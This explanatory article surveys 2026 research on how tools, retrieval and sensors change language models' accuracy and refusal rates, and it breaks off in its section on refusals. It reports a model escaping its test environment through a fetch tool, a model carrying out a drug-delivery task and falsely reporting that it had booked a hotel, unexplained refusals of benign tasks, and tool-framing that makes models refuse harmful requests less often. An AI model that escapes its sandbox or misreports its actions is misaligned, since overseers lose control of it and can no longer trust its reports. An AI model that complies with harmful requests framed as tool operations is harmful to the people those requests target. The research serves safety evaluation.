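# How AI systems change when tools, retrieval or sensors are attached

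## What is an input channel, and what does a performance figure cover?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers publish test scores with each new model, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly or programming tasks it completed. In everyday use, the model seldom works from the user's words alone. It may also receive web pages from a search engine, internal documents from a company archive, or photographs from a phone. An input channel is any route, such as a tool, a retrieval system or a sensor, by which this outside information reaches the model during use. Channels often improve answers, but they can also make them worse or change which requests the model refuses. Either of these effects is hard to predict from a test score measured without the channel.

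### Model and system

A model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, regardless of what a user types or a tool returns. A system is the model plus everything used with it, including tools, documents, sensors, often filters that screen requests, and a harness. The harness is the software that formats the model's inputs, runs its tool calls and manages its memory.

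Two systems can have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on its tests of new models, covers such a pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is offered to vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks at a computer's command line, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about two standard errors of the difference. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the safeguards made Fable fail some tasks.

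A system may contain a second model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Opus 5 also has its own fallback for cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5's safety checks cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's message, and any of them can trigger the switch. So a web page returned by a search tool can change which model writes the answer.

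### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether it is raining in Lisbon, and the model has no input channel. The harness combines the question with the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) and any earlier turns of the conversation. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens go into the context window, the text the model can process at one time. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the window held up to a million tokens. The model uses the window's contents to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

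Everything in that answer comes from the model's weights or its context window. Neither contains today's weather, so the best reply is that the information is unavailable, and the worst is a confident guess.

Now the operator attaches a weather tool. The harness places a tool schema in the window, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and arguments. A minimal one might look like this:

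```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Current weather for a city",
 "arguments": {"city": "text"}}
```

For the model this is simply more text to process. The request then runs as follows.

1. From the schema and the question, the model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in the arguments.
2. The harness detects the call, pauses the model and runs the actual weather program. The model itself executes nothing.
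3. The program returns its data. The harness turns them into text and adds that text to the window.
4. The model resumes from the longer window, and either answers or makes another call.

A tool's schema takes up space in the context window even if the model never calls the tool. Showing a model a schema without telling it to use the tool is called tool exposure, and models respond to it very differently. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with suitable tools attached on 160 questions that needed fresh or obscure facts and did not mention the tools. GPT-4 made an appropriate call in its first reply 10% of the time, while Llama-4 did so every time. Those models are old now, but the range shows that access to search is a poor guide to whether a model will search. When models do call tools, the window can fill quickly. The input grew by a factor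 of 3.25 to 236.5, depending on the model and the task.

The tools in that study came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024 as a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Without a standard, every tool needs its own interface definition, login procedure and code for running it. MCP divides the work among a host (the application the user sees), a client inside the host that carries the messages, and a server that offers the tools and data. In the Lisbon example, the server would supply the schema and look up the weather. The model would still receive the schema as text, write a call and receive the result as text. But a stranger who wrote the server may also have written part of the text the model processes.

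Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. An operator first splits a document collection into passages and builds a search index over them. When a question arrives, the harness searches the index and adds the best few matches to the window beside the question. In this basic form, the model doesn't decide whether to search. If the search misses the right passage, the model must rely on its weights.

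With a camera the route is longer, and most of it lies outside what people usually think of as AI. Light strikes a sensor, a processor adjusts colour and noise, software compresses the picture, a driver passes it along, and the harness may resize it. Then an encoder, which turns images or sounds into the numbers a language model processes, converts the result. Each step can alter those numbers. Pitchai Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, argues that engineers should therefore count drivers and image processing as part of the model's working environment. This white paper on industrial devices draws on vendor documentation and earlier research and has no new experiments, but the description of the route is uncontroversial.

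An input path is everything that information passes through between its source and the model, including hardware, software and formatting. For the weather tool, the path includes the weather service and the code that turns its data into a sentence. For RAG, it includes how the operator splits the documents and the order in which the harness pastes the passages.

### What a score estimates

V(M, T, P) is the average number of points that a model M earns over all the tasks in a population T when its input arrives through a path P. For each task, the path determines what reaches the model's context window, the model answers, and a grader awards points. Nobody can run all the tasks, so an evaluator runs a sample and publishes the sample's average as an estimate of V(M, T, P).

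A larger sample brings the estimate closer to V(M, T, P). If a customer connects the model through a different path P′, the customer needs to know V(M, T, P′), which the evaluator never sampled. The two values may be close, but the error bars on the published score cover only random variation in the sampled tasks and runs, not the difference between P and P′.

That distance, when the change of path consists in adding a channel, is the channel effect:

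channel effect = V(M, T, P with the channel) − V(M, T, P without the channel)

Tests run under matched conditions when they use the same model and the same tasks and differ in one stated respect, as the two sides do here. If the points measure accuracy, a positive effect means that the channel helped, but they can also measure other things, such as refusals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* reports Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks with clear links to crime when it worked through a graphical interface, but refused the same tasks without one.

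"With the channel" is ambiguous, because a channel can be attached without being used. When Song and colleagues compared accuracy with and without MCP tools, they told the models to use the tools and kept only the runs in which the models called them. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of using the tools. If an operator attaches a tool and lets the model decide whether to call it, the model may do so in only some runs, and the effect across all runs can be quite different.

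Software engineers had a version of this idea well before chatbots. In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, described what Google's engineers had learned from maintaining prediction systems, whose models combine many input signals. Changing the values of one signal, or adding or removing a signal, may change the weight that the model gives to all the others. "No inputs are ever really independent," the paper says, and it names this principle CACE, for Changing Anything Changes Everything. A model that has adapted to a badly calibrated signal may even get worse when someone corrects the signal. The paper also estimates that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. These claims came from experience, without measurements, and many of them concerned models that engineers keep retraining,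 whereas a language model's weights stay fixed. Correcting a signal can also affect language models, though, because the problem requires only a model fitted to one kind of input and a supplier who changes that input.

### What published figures state and leave out

Specified performance is the behaviour that a developer or evaluator has reported for a system under stated test conditions. A fuller description of those conditions makes the figure more useful to someone with a different system.

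Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 gives a fairly good example in its results for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be difficult for specialists and hard to answer with a quick search. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, a channel effect of 4.1 points. Anthropic lists the tools (web search, web fetch, code execution and tool calls from code), the limit of a million tokens per question and the grading model. The fetch tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because in earlier internal tests a model with unrestricted fetch could use public web services to run its own code outside the test environment. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

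Anthropic's account of the exam gives more detail than most developers provide, but it omits which search engine returned the results, how the schemas described the tools, and how much of each page entered the context window. The 4.1-point difference can't be attributed to web search alone, because Anthropic added four tools at once. A customer who uses another search engine and an ordinary fetch tool has a different input path, so neither 60.9% nor 65.0% is an estimate of performance in that setup.

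The gain from tools also differs between models. In the same comparison, tools added 4.1 points for Fable 5.1, 6.0 for the older Fable 5 and 7.0 for Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 shrinks from 4.3 points without tools to 1.4 with them. A change in scoring rules can also shift an unchanged model's score, though usually by less. In February, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools result of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating.

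Other published scores come with less detail about the test conditions. For ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Anthropic gives one score with tools and one without but does not name the tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a third-party index of results on Humanity's Last Exam, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, and notes that DeepSeek's own page does not detail the tool set. If a table listed that 60.0% beside Fable 5.1's 60.9% without tools and omitted the tool conditions, the two models would look nearly equal.

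Developers often mention the harness only in passing, which is most a problem when comparing models from rival companies. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results for Claude models come from its own harness, Claude Code. It compares them with a score of 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, taken from a public leaderboard that ran the model in OpenAI's Codex. Customers may well use each model in its own company's harness, but the difference in scores is then between combinations of model and harness. Proximal, which makes a benchmark of very long engineering tasks, runs every model in a single harness of its own. This removes the difference in harnesses, but the shared harness may suit one model better than another.

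OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and doesn't mention a harness there. OpenAI also reports that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finish 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits the speedup to both the new model and an updated Codex harness. A developer who plans to use Astra inside other software cannot tell from this how much of the speedup to expect.

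Sometimes the tested system is one that no customer has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of whether the model refuses malicious requests while it operates a computer. Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards it applies in production, which is a sensible way to learn about the model but probably understates how often the finished product refuses. Testing the whole product can reveal problems that a test of the weights alone would miss, but it leaves open which part caused them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2 about teams of experts who ran into serious operational problems while working with the model on a biology exercise. Anthropic attributed these problems to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model.

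## Do tools make a model more accurate?

Sometimes they do, by a wide margin, and sometimes they make it much less accurate. A tool supplies information or computation that the model lacks. But the model also has to decide to call it, write a correct call, find the useful part of the result and get back to the question, and it can fail at any of these. So a tool usually fixes some wrong answers and breaks some right ones. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the tool fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that the tool breaks. Then

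channel effect = (1 − a) × f − a × b

This is only arithmetic, but it shows that a tool's effect on accuracy depends heavily on *a*. A model that gets 40% right on its own can gain from a tool even if *b* is somewhat larger than *f*. For a model that gets 90% right to gain, the tool has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

### Questions that need a simulator

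PHREEQC is an open-source program that simulates the chemistry of water, including which minerals will dissolve in it. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 four-option questions built from 21 expert-checked simulations. With the simulator attached, a model had to write an input file, run the program, find the relevant number in the output and save a letter as its answer, all within 24 steps. A missing answer counted as wrong.

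The program's output can be hundreds of thousands of characters long, so the team tried two ways of giving it to the model. In one, the harness returned an outline of section headings with line numbers, and the model chose which parts to open. In the other, the harness pasted the output into the context window and cut anything beyond 100,000 characters.

| Model | Best score without simulator | With simulator, outline | With simulator, pasted text |
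|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

With the outline, five models gained between 15.0 and 41.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step without the simulator instead changed their scores by at most 8 points, in either direction. Sonnet produced 140 times as much text that way and gained 6 points.

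Gemini's score with the simulator depended on how the harness delivered the output. When Gemini had to open the output section by section, it scored 17.0 points below its best score without the simulator. This took a median of nine file reads per question and used up its steps. It gave no gradable answer to 150 of the 200 questions, in 117 cases because it ran out of steps. It got 47 of the other 50 right, but those were probably the easier questions, so it wouldn't necessarily have scored 94% with unlimited steps. When the harness pasted the text instead, the median fell to two file reads, and Gemini finished 102 questions and got 94 of them right, 6.5 points above its best score without the simulator.

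GPT-5.1's gain also depended on how the material was provided. It was 15.0 points with the outline and 24.5 points with pasted text. The model's scores varied across three repeat runs with the outline (49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0%), so the measured gain could have been as low as 9 points.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the individual answers that changed. Opus got 84 right when it answered directly. With the simulator and outline, it lost 14 of those and gained 97 others, so in the terms above, *f* was 84% and *b* was 17%. Each of the five models that gained overall also lost between 10 and 32 correct answers, and the team concludes that tool use is never purely additive.

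The lost answers are weak evidence that the simulator damaged knowledge the models had, because many of them may have been lucky guesses. Guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and the models scored only 27.0% to 42.0% when answering directly. If all their correct direct answers had been luck, a model with the simulator would get those questions right about as often as it gets questions right in general. This is close to what happened with two of the models. Opus kept 83.3% of its correct direct answers and solved 83.5% of all questions with the simulator, while GPT-5.2 kept 56.4% and solved 54.0%. GPT-5.4 did somewhat worse on the questions it had answered correctly without the simulator, keeping 64.8% of them against 72.5% solved overall.

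### Tasks the models could already do

Song and colleagues found the opposite overall in the tests of MCP tools described earlier. Access to the tools lowered accuracy by a relative 9.5% on average across six models, so a score of 80% would fall to about 72%. The average decline was 1.4% on choosing the right continuation of a caption or how-to article, 10.2% on exam-style reasoning and 17.0% on writing short Python programs.

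Most of these questions contain everything needed to answer them, and the models often scored 80% or more unaided. A web search or an encyclopedia therefore had few wrong answers to correct and many chances to make a right answer wrong. The largest gain fits this pattern. GPT-4 had the lowest unaided score of the six models on the MATH exam questions, 39%, and tools raised it to 65%. At the other extreme, Qwen-2.5 fell from 79% to 38% on one of the programming sets.

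The comparison covers only runs in which the models used the tools as told, so the 9.5% is the average drop in scores when a model is made to consult tools on questions where it mostly doesn't need them. The programming figure looks too high. Recalculating it from the paper's table of scores gives a decline of about 14%, which would lower the overall average decline to roughly 8.5%.

The extra input didn't improve accuracy either. Input grew most for Claude-4 on the caption and how-to questions, where the model processed 0.04 million tokens without tools and 9.46 million with them, and became 3.3% less accurate.

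*TIDE-Bench*, by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), gives a clearer breakdown by task. The team ran eight models on six question sets, both without tools and with a search engine and a program for running Python. The models could choose whether to use the tools.

| Question set | What it asks for | Average change with tools, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A single, often obscure fact | +25.9 |
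| HotpotQA | Facts combined from several articles | +4.1 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | −0.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −2.4 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | −3.3 |
| SQuAD v2 | Reading questions, some with no answer | −7.4 |

Search helps most when one retrieved sentence settles the question. HotpotQA questions also require the model to combine the facts it finds. SQuAD v2 also tests whether the model notices that a question has no answer, and Li and colleagues suggest that extra passages interfere with that judgment. In mathematics, Python can't help until the model has turned the problem into a correct program, which is often the hard part.

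The effect of tools varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On SimpleQA, search raised the open model Qwen3-32B from 5.8% to 45.0%, but GPT-5 only from 51.0% to 60.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 3.7 points lower with tools on average across the six sets. However, it made only 0.012 calls per question, or about 36 in 3,000 questions, so bad search results can't explain the drop. The cause may have been the instructions about tools, or chance. All the models had to write their calls in a custom tag format, which may also have led GPT-5.4 to make fewer calls. These results are therefore poor evidence of how well GPT-5.4 uses tools.

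The test should have favoured the tools in two ways, which makes the losses in mathematics harder to dismiss. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens with tools but only 2,048 without. If a set had more than 500 questions, the team kept only the 500 on which a small model had done worst without tools.

### The tool-use tax

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why a calculator would make a model worse at arithmetic problems. They use the term "tool-use tax" for the accuracy a model loses to the procedure of calling tools, not to errors in the tools' results. (Kaituo Zhang led this study, and Ke Zhang led the one on water chemistry.)

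The study tested three fairly small or old models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, on 500 questions from GSM8K and 357 from HotpotQA. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. Each question appeared once in its original form and four times with added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't help solve it, such as a remark about someone else's sales. The models had a calculator for GSM8K, and for HotpotQA they could also search and read the passages supplied with the question.

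The study runs the same questions under four conditions, each adding one thing to the previous condition. The scores here are Qwen3-4B's on GSM8K.

1. **Plain reasoning (85.44%).** The model has no tool and works through the problem in text.
2. **Function-calling format (84.84%).** The prompt takes the form used for tool calls, but there is still no tool.
3. **No-op tool (30.64%).** The model can call the calculator, but the call returns nothing useful.
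4. **Full tool (52.08%).** The calculator works.

Each difference between neighbours has a name:

style cost = 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60

protocol cost = 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20

execution gain = 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44

total gap = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36

The total is the full-tool score minus the plain-reasoning score, because the scores in between cancel out. By this breakdown, the calculator raised Qwen3-4B's score by 21 points, but having to go through the calling procedure lowered it by 54. Here are the results for all three models, in percentage points.

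| Task and model | Style cost | Protocol cost | Execution gain | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

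On HotpotQA the total gaps are small, and those of the two stronger models could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. A word problem requires a chain of calculations, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A HotpotQA answer is usually a short fact, which a model can often recover from part of the evidence or from its weights even if a tool call goes badly.

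Tools also had opposite effects on HotpotQA in the two studies, lowering scores in the tax study and raising them by 4.1 points in TIDE-Bench. The tax study's prompts already contained the passages, so its search tool could add no new information, whereas the one in TIDE-Bench fetched articles from Wikipedia.

The study attributes the GSM8K losses to capability overlap. Each model got some questions right with the full tool but wrong with the no-op tool, apparently because of the calculator's output. Capability overlap is the share of these questions that the model also solves by plain reasoning. Qwen3-4B had 673 such questions on GSM8K and solved 603 of them (89.6%) without any tool. The other two models had overlaps of 94.0% and 95.4%. Most of the execution gain therefore came from questions the models could already solve without a tool.

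A high overlap is to be expected when models solve 85% to 91% of all the questions unaided, as these did on GSM8K. The comparison is more informative on HotpotQA. Qwen3-32B's overlap there was 67.2%, below its unaided score of 84.15%, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 56.1%, below its unaided score of 87.06%. The tools therefore helped disproportionately with questions that the models couldn't answer alone, but this involves fewer than 60 answers per model, out of 1,785.

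The team also ran two oracle conditions, which replace one part of the system with a perfect version. When they removed all the misleading sentences (distractors), the full-tool score on GSM8K barely changed for Qwen3-4B (52.08% to 52.48%) and rose by 4 points for Qwen3-32B, so distractors were not the main problem. When they made the calculator return the correct final answer regardless of the model's input, Qwen3-4B's score rose to 89.20%. They took this to suggest that the weak point is the computation rather than the evidence.

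That second inference is shaky, because giving a model the answer should raise its score whatever its weakness is. Yet GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24% with a calculator that always returned the right final answer, compared with 90.72% without a calculator. One possible reason is that the calculator returned the final answer even when the model entered an intermediate step. If the model enters 48 ÷ 2 while solving Natalia's problem, gets back 72, and then adds the 48 from April, it ends up with 120.

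### How much of the tax is real?

The estimate of the protocol cost depends on the no-op tool, which on GSM8K was a calculator that returned nothing useful. The prompt told models to call the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head", so a model that obeyed could not finish the problem. Part of the fall to 30.64% therefore comes from combining a broken calculator with an instruction not to work without it, a situation that doesn't arise with a working calculator.

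The protocol cost and the execution gain are both calculated from the no-op score, so if that score is too low, both are too large by the same amount. If the no-op tool had returned an instruction to do the sums unaided, and Qwen3-4B had then scored 60% (an invented number), the protocol cost would be −24.84 and the execution gain would be −7.92. The total would still be −33.36, but the working calculator would appear to reduce accuracy.

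The size of each part also depends on the order in which the changes from plain reasoning to full tool use are made, unless each change has the same effect regardless of the others. Some of the order is fixed, since a model can't use a tool's result before calling the tool. But one could also paste correct intermediate results into a plain-reasoning prompt, count the improvement as the value of computation, and attribute the rest of the gap to the calling procedure. That would probably give a different split, but none of the study's seven conditions does this. It is also unclear whether the loss from style, which was measured with no tool present, would be the same for a model that had one.

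Counting individual answers avoids both problems, because it compares only plain reasoning and the full tool, not the steps in between. With the working calculator, Qwen3-4B got 1,198 of 2,500 GSM8K items wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that it had also got 20.6% of those wrong by plain reasoning. The calculator therefore broke about 951 right answers and fixed about 117 wrong ones, so in the formula *b* was 45% and *f* was 32%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 52%, which is a real loss even if its division into parts is doubtful.

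Some of the "tax" may come from writing down less reasoning rather than from tool calling itself. The plain-reasoning prompt asked the model to work step by step before answering, while the calculator prompt asked for the final answer first, followed by a brief explanation. Qwen3-4B made only 1.41 calls per item, and in 58.4% of its failures the researchers found too few successful calculation steps to reach the answer.

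The team's remedy also suggests that unfinished work is part of the problem. They trained a small classifier to check the work when the model was about to answer, and to require another calculator call if it looked unfinished. On questions not used in training, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%. Also asking the model to reason in words before the next call raised accuracy to 74.88% and closed three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning. The same treatment closed only 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini, so unfinished work can't be the whole explanation.

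The loss also occurs without the added distractors, which matter less than the study's framing suggests. On the original GSM8K questions, the gaps were 39.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.4 for Qwen3-32B and 17.8 for GPT-4.1-mini, all larger than the averages in the table.

The choice of harness seems to matter much more. In TIDE-Bench, Qwen3-4B also solved GSM8K problems with and without tools, but its score fell by 2.8 points with tools instead of 33. It was free to ignore Python there and almost always did. The large loss therefore occurs when a prompt forces small models to use a tool for work they can do themselves. It would be rash to subtract 54 points, or even 14, from the expected score of a current model that chooses when to call a tool. In the water-chemistry tests, where the models could not do the work themselves, any such loss was much smaller than the gain from tools for the five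 models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Better answers, thinner reasoning

All of these scores depend on the final answer alone. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examined how models reach their answers. They collected 1,679 competition problems, called PYMATH, for which running Python is useful but can't replace mathematical argument. They then tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes.

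On average, the share of correct final answers rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, at 19.3 points. Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5 and GPT-5 gained 4.4, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3.

With the tool, the solutions behind the right answers got somewhat worse. For example, a model asked to find the smallest value of an expression might derive it without the tool, but with the tool it tends to compute many values and report the smallest it finds. That number may be correct, but checking many cases doesn't prove that no smaller value exists. The model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, which the researchers call tool-induced myopia.

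Models' solutions did worse on three measures when the models had a code interpreter. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without the tool and preferred the unaided one 52.4% of the time on average. With the interpreter, the share of the reference solution's steps missing from the models' solutions rose from 46.2% to 48.8%. The average score from a separate model that grades individual steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. Arithmetic errors became rarer with the interpreter, but errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common.

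These shifts are modest, and there are exceptions. The judge narrowly preferred o4-mini's tool-assisted solutions and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's, and those are the two models whose answers improved most. The measures also cover only solutions with correct final answers. A model that solves more problems with the tool has probably added some harder ones, and its reasoning on those may be patchier just because they are harder. Difficulty could also explain why reasoning gets worse as the number of tool calls rises, since models tend to make more calls on hard problems.

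The best direct evidence comes from reading the solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read ten from each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the problem exists, but the figure is a poor estimate of how common it is, because they read only solutions that the automatic measures had marked as suspicious.

They also added one sentence to the prompt, telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints. The judge then preferred its solutions to those of the ordinary tool-using version 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored with no tool. The added sentence is probably not worth using when only the final number matters. There is more reason to use it when a proof is needed, though the proof should still be checked.

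### When to expect a gain

Whether a tool helps depends largely on why the model fails without it. A large gain is likely if the model lacks a fact that a search can find, as with the obscure facts in SimpleQA, or can't carry out a calculation that a program can, as in the water simulations. If the difficulty lies in setting up the problem, combining evidence or noticing that no answer exists, search and Python don't remove it. If the model already gets nine questions in ten right, a tool can add little, and a prompt that forces the model to call it can substantially reduce accuracy.

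The model must also be able to operate the tool within the limits on steps and text. Experts who reviewed the failures in the water-chemistry study by Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 often ran a wrong simulation with confidence, or didn't use the right number when it was in the output. Opus 4.6 failed more often because of subtle flaws in its input files, or because it repeated runs until it ran out of steps. An operator can reduce some of these failures. Pasting in the output itself instead of an outline raised the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by 9.5 and 7.5 points.

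Tools improved most results for 2026's stronger models, but the gains varied widely. On the chemistry questions, the simulator added about 41 points for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and 37.5 for GPT-5.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added only 4 to 7 points for newer Anthropic models. The questions probably explain more of this difference than the models do, because the exam's answers are hard to look up, while the simulator could compute the answer to every chemistry question.

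All of these tests end in one short answer that a grader can check. They don't cover long jobs, such as repeated edits to a document, where small losses can accumulate. They also don't cover tools whose descriptions change or conflict.

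## Why do models refuse less when a tool is attached?

Tools also affect which requests a model will carry out. Developers have mostly measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, in plain conversation. In 2026, several research teams tested models with and without tools on the same harmful requests or close rewordings of them. Almost every model refused less often with tools, though the size of the drop varied greatly.

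The most careful comparison comes from KU Leuven. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The requests came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using models, which supplies simulated functions that could carry out each task. In one task, the user wants the model to book a hotel and tell clients where to collect drugs. Qwen3-32B refused this in conversation. With tools attached, it searched for a hotel, emailed three clients, and falsely reported that it had booked the hotel.

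### From conversation to action in five steps

The team presented each request under five conditions.

1. In plain conversation, the model has a short system prompt and no tools, and the prompt asks for an answer in prose.
2. Agentic framing swaps in a system prompt that describes an autonomous assistant and tells it to use tools. There are still no tools.
3. The weaker form of tool exposure adds schemas for seven general tools, such as email and web search, and for the functions that the harmful task needs. The prompt still asks for prose, and the system prompt no longer tells the model to make tool calls.
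4. The stronger form of tool exposure is the same, except that the system prompt again tells the model to make tool calls.
5. In the action condition, the tools stay visible and the prompt asks the model to carry out the request with them.

These are the refusal rates for three of the models. The number at the end of each name is roughly how many billion weights the model has.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
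|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Agentic framing, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, weaker form | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools visible, stronger form | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Told to act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

The refusal rates of these three models are within 4 points of each other in conversation, but 68 points apart when the prompt tells the models to act. A buyer who compared only the conversational rates could not tell which model to trust with tools. Across all eight models, the total drop in refusal rate ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points.

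Refusals fell in all eight models once tool schemas were visible, by 6 to 39 percentage points even in the weaker form of exposure. Depending on the model, the weaker form accounts for 23% to 62% of the total drop, and the stronger form for 35% to 88%. Llama-3.1-70B refused 89.2% of requests in conversation, 64.2% with tools visible in the stronger form, and 60.7% when told to act, so exposure accounts for 25 points of its 28.5-point drop. For Qwen3-32B, most of the drop came from the instruction to act. Agentic framing by itself had little effect, so language about autonomy doesn't explain the drop.

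Conditions 2 and 4 share a system prompt and a request for prose, and differ mainly in whether tools are present. Comparing them gives good evidence that tool exposure itself lowers refusals. It doesn't show which tools matter, because the team added the general tools and the task's own functions together. Ordinary instruction-following also plays a part, since restoring the instruction to make tool calls lowered refusals by a further 2 to 16 points.

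### How large is the drop?

The team changed its way of counting refusals at the same step at which it added the tools. In the first two conditions, a second model read each reply and judged whether it was a refusal. In the other three, a program checked whether the model had called one of the functions for the harmful task. (How to design around this kind of problem is a matter for a later section.)

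Checking only for tool calls can miss harm, because a model that ignored the tools and wrote out harmful instructions would apparently count as having refused. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows that models can do this. In its tests, seven small open models were given a web-page reader and harmful requests that included a web address. Mistral-7B used the reader for only 7.8% of requests but gave a harmful answer without it to another 59.5%. Counting such answers as refusals would make refusals with tools look too common, so the true drop would be larger than the reported one.

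The results could also err in the other direction, by overstating how often models without tools refuse because a task is harmful. AgentHarm's tasks call for actions, and a model with no tools may decline simply because it can't perform them. Rodríguez and colleagues left out replies that cited only missing tools, but many refusals gave no reason at all. Unexplained refusals made up 65.0 of Llama-3.1-8B's 94.1 points. The same model gave unexplained refusals to 20.8% of benign tasks, so some of its unexplained refusals of harmful tasks probably had nothing to do with harm.

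Counting only refusals that mention harm lowers Llama-3.1-8B's conversational refusal rate to 29.0%. That count is too strict, because "I can't help with that" is a normal way to refuse on safety grounds, but Llama's 84-point drop is still probably an overestimate. The drops for some other models are more reliable, because all of Gemma-4-12B's conversational refusals mentioned harm, and so did nearly all of Qwen3-8B's, whose refusal rate fell from 97.1% to 53.7%.

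The conversational and action tests each covered a single exchange, so the Leuven team also ran AgentHarm's tasks over multiple turns, with the benchmark's simulated tools. Refusal rates differed from the single-turn ones by 6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Llama-3.1-8B was again the exception, as its refusal rate rose from 7.5% in one turn to 31.6% over several. It was also the least competent at doing harm. When it called a harmful function, it met all of the task's criteria in 5.9% of runs, compared with 59.4% for Gemma-4-31B.

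How much refusals drop may also depend on how the request is worded. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used 1,040 matched pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated a harmful request directly, and the other expressed the same aim as tool operations.

| Model | Refused when stated directly | Refused as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
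| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

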